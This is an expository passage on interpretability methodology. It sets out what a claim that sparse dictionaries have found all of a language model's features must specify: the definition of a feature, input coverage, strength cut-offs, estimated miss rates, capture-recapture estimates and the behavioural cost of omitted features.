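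One could also define a feature as a direction whose variance exceeds a stated cut-off in a stated layer, which would make the count reproducible and, with enough data, complete, though it may have little to do with what the network does. Braun and colleagues, as Shi and colleagues recount, found that the direction of greatest variance in one layer had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 entries for this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's outputs used two. A definition based on variance would rank this direction first and leave out a feature that is decisive on one token in 100,000.

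Of the three, the lower bound on directions seems the most secure, because it needs neither a comparison nor a special definition.

### What a completeness claim has to state

Showing that a method has found all of a model's features first requires defining "feature", because different definitions can change the count by a factor of ten or more. The definition should say which layer the claim covers, whether a circle is one feature or two, and when two entries count as the same feature. It should also say whether a specific feature, such as "words beginning with S in English poems", counts in addition to its parts.

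No method can find a feature that the inputs never activate. A feature absent from a million independent documents could still occur in as many as three per million (with 95% confidence). A list of features compiled from web text may be complete for web text but have large gaps for computer code.

A claim to have found all features also needs a cut-off for strength, because "all features" can only mean all features above a certain frequency and size. The cut-off should come from a calculation or an experiment, such as planting artificial directions, rather than from the weakest feature the method found.

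The claim then needs an estimate of how many features above the cut-off the method would miss. If the method finds all of 100 planted features, its detection rate is unlikely to be below 97%. That applies only to features like the planted ones, so correlated, hierarchical or curved features need their own tests. Researchers can also check whether the method finds properties they already know about. Shi and colleagues report that, in networks trained on chess, dictionaries scored 0.48 for coverage of known properties of the board, while decoders trained to find those properties scored 0.98 on the same activations. The dictionaries had therefore missed much of the information about the board that the activations contained.

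The overlap between two runs can be used to estimate how many features are missing, as ecologists estimate a population by catching animals twice, if every feature is equally easy to find and the runs are independent. If two runs find a and b features and have c in common, the estimated total is ab/c. For the two GPT-2 dictionaries, this gives about 3,270, which would make each of them 94% complete. In the simulations by Korznikov and colleagues, however, the autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features. If two runs each found the same 250 of 3,200 features, the formula would give a total of 250.

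Finally, a claim should state how much of the model's behaviour depends on what the method left out, and the choice of scale greatly affects how large that loss appears. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-entry reconstruction, which avoided 98.2% of the damage that setting the layer to zero would cause. But with the same replacement, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The second figure gives a much better idea of how much was missing.

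Measuring unexplained variance can't replace such a test, because a component with little of the variance can have a large effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues in which a component with typically 6% to 7% of the variance of a concept's direction had most of the effect on the output. Swapping this component for another concept's brought the other concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping everything else.

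Average behaviour can also hide the absence of a rare feature. Suppose a missing feature is active on one token in 100,000, and leaving it out increases the prediction loss on that token by 5, which is a very large increase. The average loss would rise by only 0.00005. The test therefore has to include inputs chosen to activate rare features, and these are hardest to choose for features nobody has thought of.
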